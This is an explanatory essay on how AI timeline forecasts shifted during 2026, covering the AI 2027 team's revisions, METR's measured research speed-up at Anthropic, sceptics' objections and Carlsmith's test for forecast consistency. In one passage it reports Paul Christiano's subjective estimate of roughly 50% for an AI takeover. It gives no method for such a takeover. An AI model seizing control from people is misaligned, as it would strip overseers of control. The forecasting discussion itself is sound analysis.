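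Corrections to the forecasting model, rather than any slowdown in AI, accounted for most of the shift to later dates in the AI 2027 scenario, and the dates soon moved earlier again. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus took the later dates as proof that the scenario had been a fantasy, and wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that human-level AI was not coming in 2027.

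| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last revision is larger than it looks, because a superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder.

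In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. They had estimated that task length was doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to 4 months and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months.

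### The surprise of November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded to METR's study of Anthropic, which they read as showing that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's. The forecasters now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

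Ryan Greenblatt was also surprised. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

The team produced the new dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste as a straight line gave July or September 2027, while extending the uplift that staff report as an exponential gave mid-2028. The straight line assumes no further acceleration, so the forecast that AI will soon match the best researchers doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

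They also went back to the AI Futures Model and kept only the runs that matched the estimated speed-up. In these runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median date moved later, because this required AI's contribution to have grown more slowly than it had in most of the runs they had kept.

Keeping only the matching runs makes sense if the model is sound and events took an unlikely course. But the surprise is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose someone was 90% sure that the model was sound, and gave a speed-up this large a 4% chance if the model was sound and a 40% chance if it wasn't. After seeing the speed-up, they should be only about 47% sure. Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong inputs and mistakes in the model's structure. They call this analysis highly preliminary and reached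 no strong conclusion about where they had gone wrong.

Other forecasters are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default outcome.

Ramez Naam thinks the forecasters are extending the wrong trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that tests with clear right answers overstate how well AI does messy real work. He compares the forecasts with OpenAI's record of the length of tasks that AI completes inside the company with 80% success. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would imply. This is a strong objection to dates based on task length, but a weaker one to the November forecast, which is based mainly on how fast Anthropic's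 models are improving. However, the index that tracks this improvement also leaves out messy work.

### Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that takeoff would probably be slow by his economic test. In November 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI has moved much faster than he anticipated. The recent developments that changed his mind most were AI's performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science and the reports from METR and Anthropic on Anthropic's pace.

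Christiano's change of mind is stronger evidence than a similar forecast from someone who has always expected a fast takeoff. But he and the AI Futures team both relied heavily on METR's study, so their forecasts aren't independent of each other. If Anthropic's scores rose mainly because it adopted reasoning training late, both forecasts are probably too early.

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the text of three lectures, he says that nobody has a quantitative model or a reference class for the chance of an AI takeover, so any figure is a subjective opinion. His own estimate is roughly 50% if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can.

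### What early hits can confirm

In April 2026, the AI Futures team judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and in August they raised this to 70–90%. By November they thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. This is a good record for such a specific story, but so far it covers only events before AI does all the research. Many people who doubt an intelligence explosion also expected better coding agents and rising revenue.

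Suppose someone gives rapid takeoff a 20% chance, and that the events of 2026 had a 60% chance if a rapid takeoff is coming and 40% if it isn't. Those events should raise the estimate only to 27%. The speed-up at Anthropic is better evidence than most because fewer sceptics expected it, but it happened while people were still doing much of the work.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast shows that a forecast can get the date wrong even when most of its assumptions are right. She predicted when human-level AI would arrive by estimating how much computing it would need and when companies could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of her disputed assumptions held up, but that her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. Computing and algorithms both improved faster than forecasters had assumed. If human-level AI needed a trillion times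 more effective computing, reaching that amount would take about 25 years if effective computing tripled every year, but 12 years if it grew tenfold every year.

Forecasts of what happens after full automation have even less support. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and 60% within three years. He had raised these by judgement from the model's 26% and 43%, mainly to account for the automation of chip production and the wider economy. In the model's median case, better research taste alone wasn't enough for an explosion, because each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last, though the doublings got faster in 38% of the runs.

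Kokotajlo wrote at the time that he trusted the model less on takeoff than on dates. He thought the dispute about how to model takeoff mattered more than the input values, and he expected little evidence within a year that would settle it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, another *AI 2027* author gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, but says he doesn't think anyone knows how fast recursive self-improvement will go.

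### Carlsmith's test

Forecasters can check their own consistency without waiting for a takeoff. The possible changes to their forecast, weighted by probability, should average zero. A forecaster can still predict the likely direction of their next revision, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the common belief that they shouldn't be able to a misconception.

Suppose someone gives rapid takeoff a 30% chance and thinks there is a 75% chance that next month's news will raise their estimate to 36%. That is consistent if the news would otherwise lower it to 12%, because the weighted average is still 30%. For the same reason, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold.

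A forecaster's dates can also keep slipping predictably, even if the forecaster has done nothing wrong. If human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the ten years from 2027 to 2036, the median is the end of 2031. There is a 90% chance that it will not arrive in 2027, and if it doesn't, the median shifts to the middle of 2032.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo said he had private information that pointed to somewhat shorter timelines, and that he expected his next revision to be in that direction. By Carlsmith's test, he should already have moved his forecast as far as that information justified on average. The following April, his median moved earlier by more than a year, though his published reasons were new test results and better models. He had also thought it more likely than not that the benchmark trends would slow within a year or two, which would have made his dates later.

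The table shows three revisions in a row towards earlier dates, but this is only weak evidence that the team keeps reacting too slowly. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. The size of the November revision doesn't fail the test either, because forecasters can reasonably change their minds a great deal when they see evidence they had thought very unlikely.

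Mowshowitz accuses others of the mistake Carlsmith describes. He argues that AI companies had been reporting a similar speed-up for months, and that anyone who expected METR to confirm it should already have changed their forecast.

The test applies to both sceptics and believers. Suppose a sceptic gives rapid takeoff a 2% chance, but thinks it 50% likely that next year's models will raise that estimate to 10%. The sceptic's estimate should already be at least 5%. A believer at 80% who sees a 50% chance that the acceleration will fade, and would then drop to 20%, should be at 60% or less.
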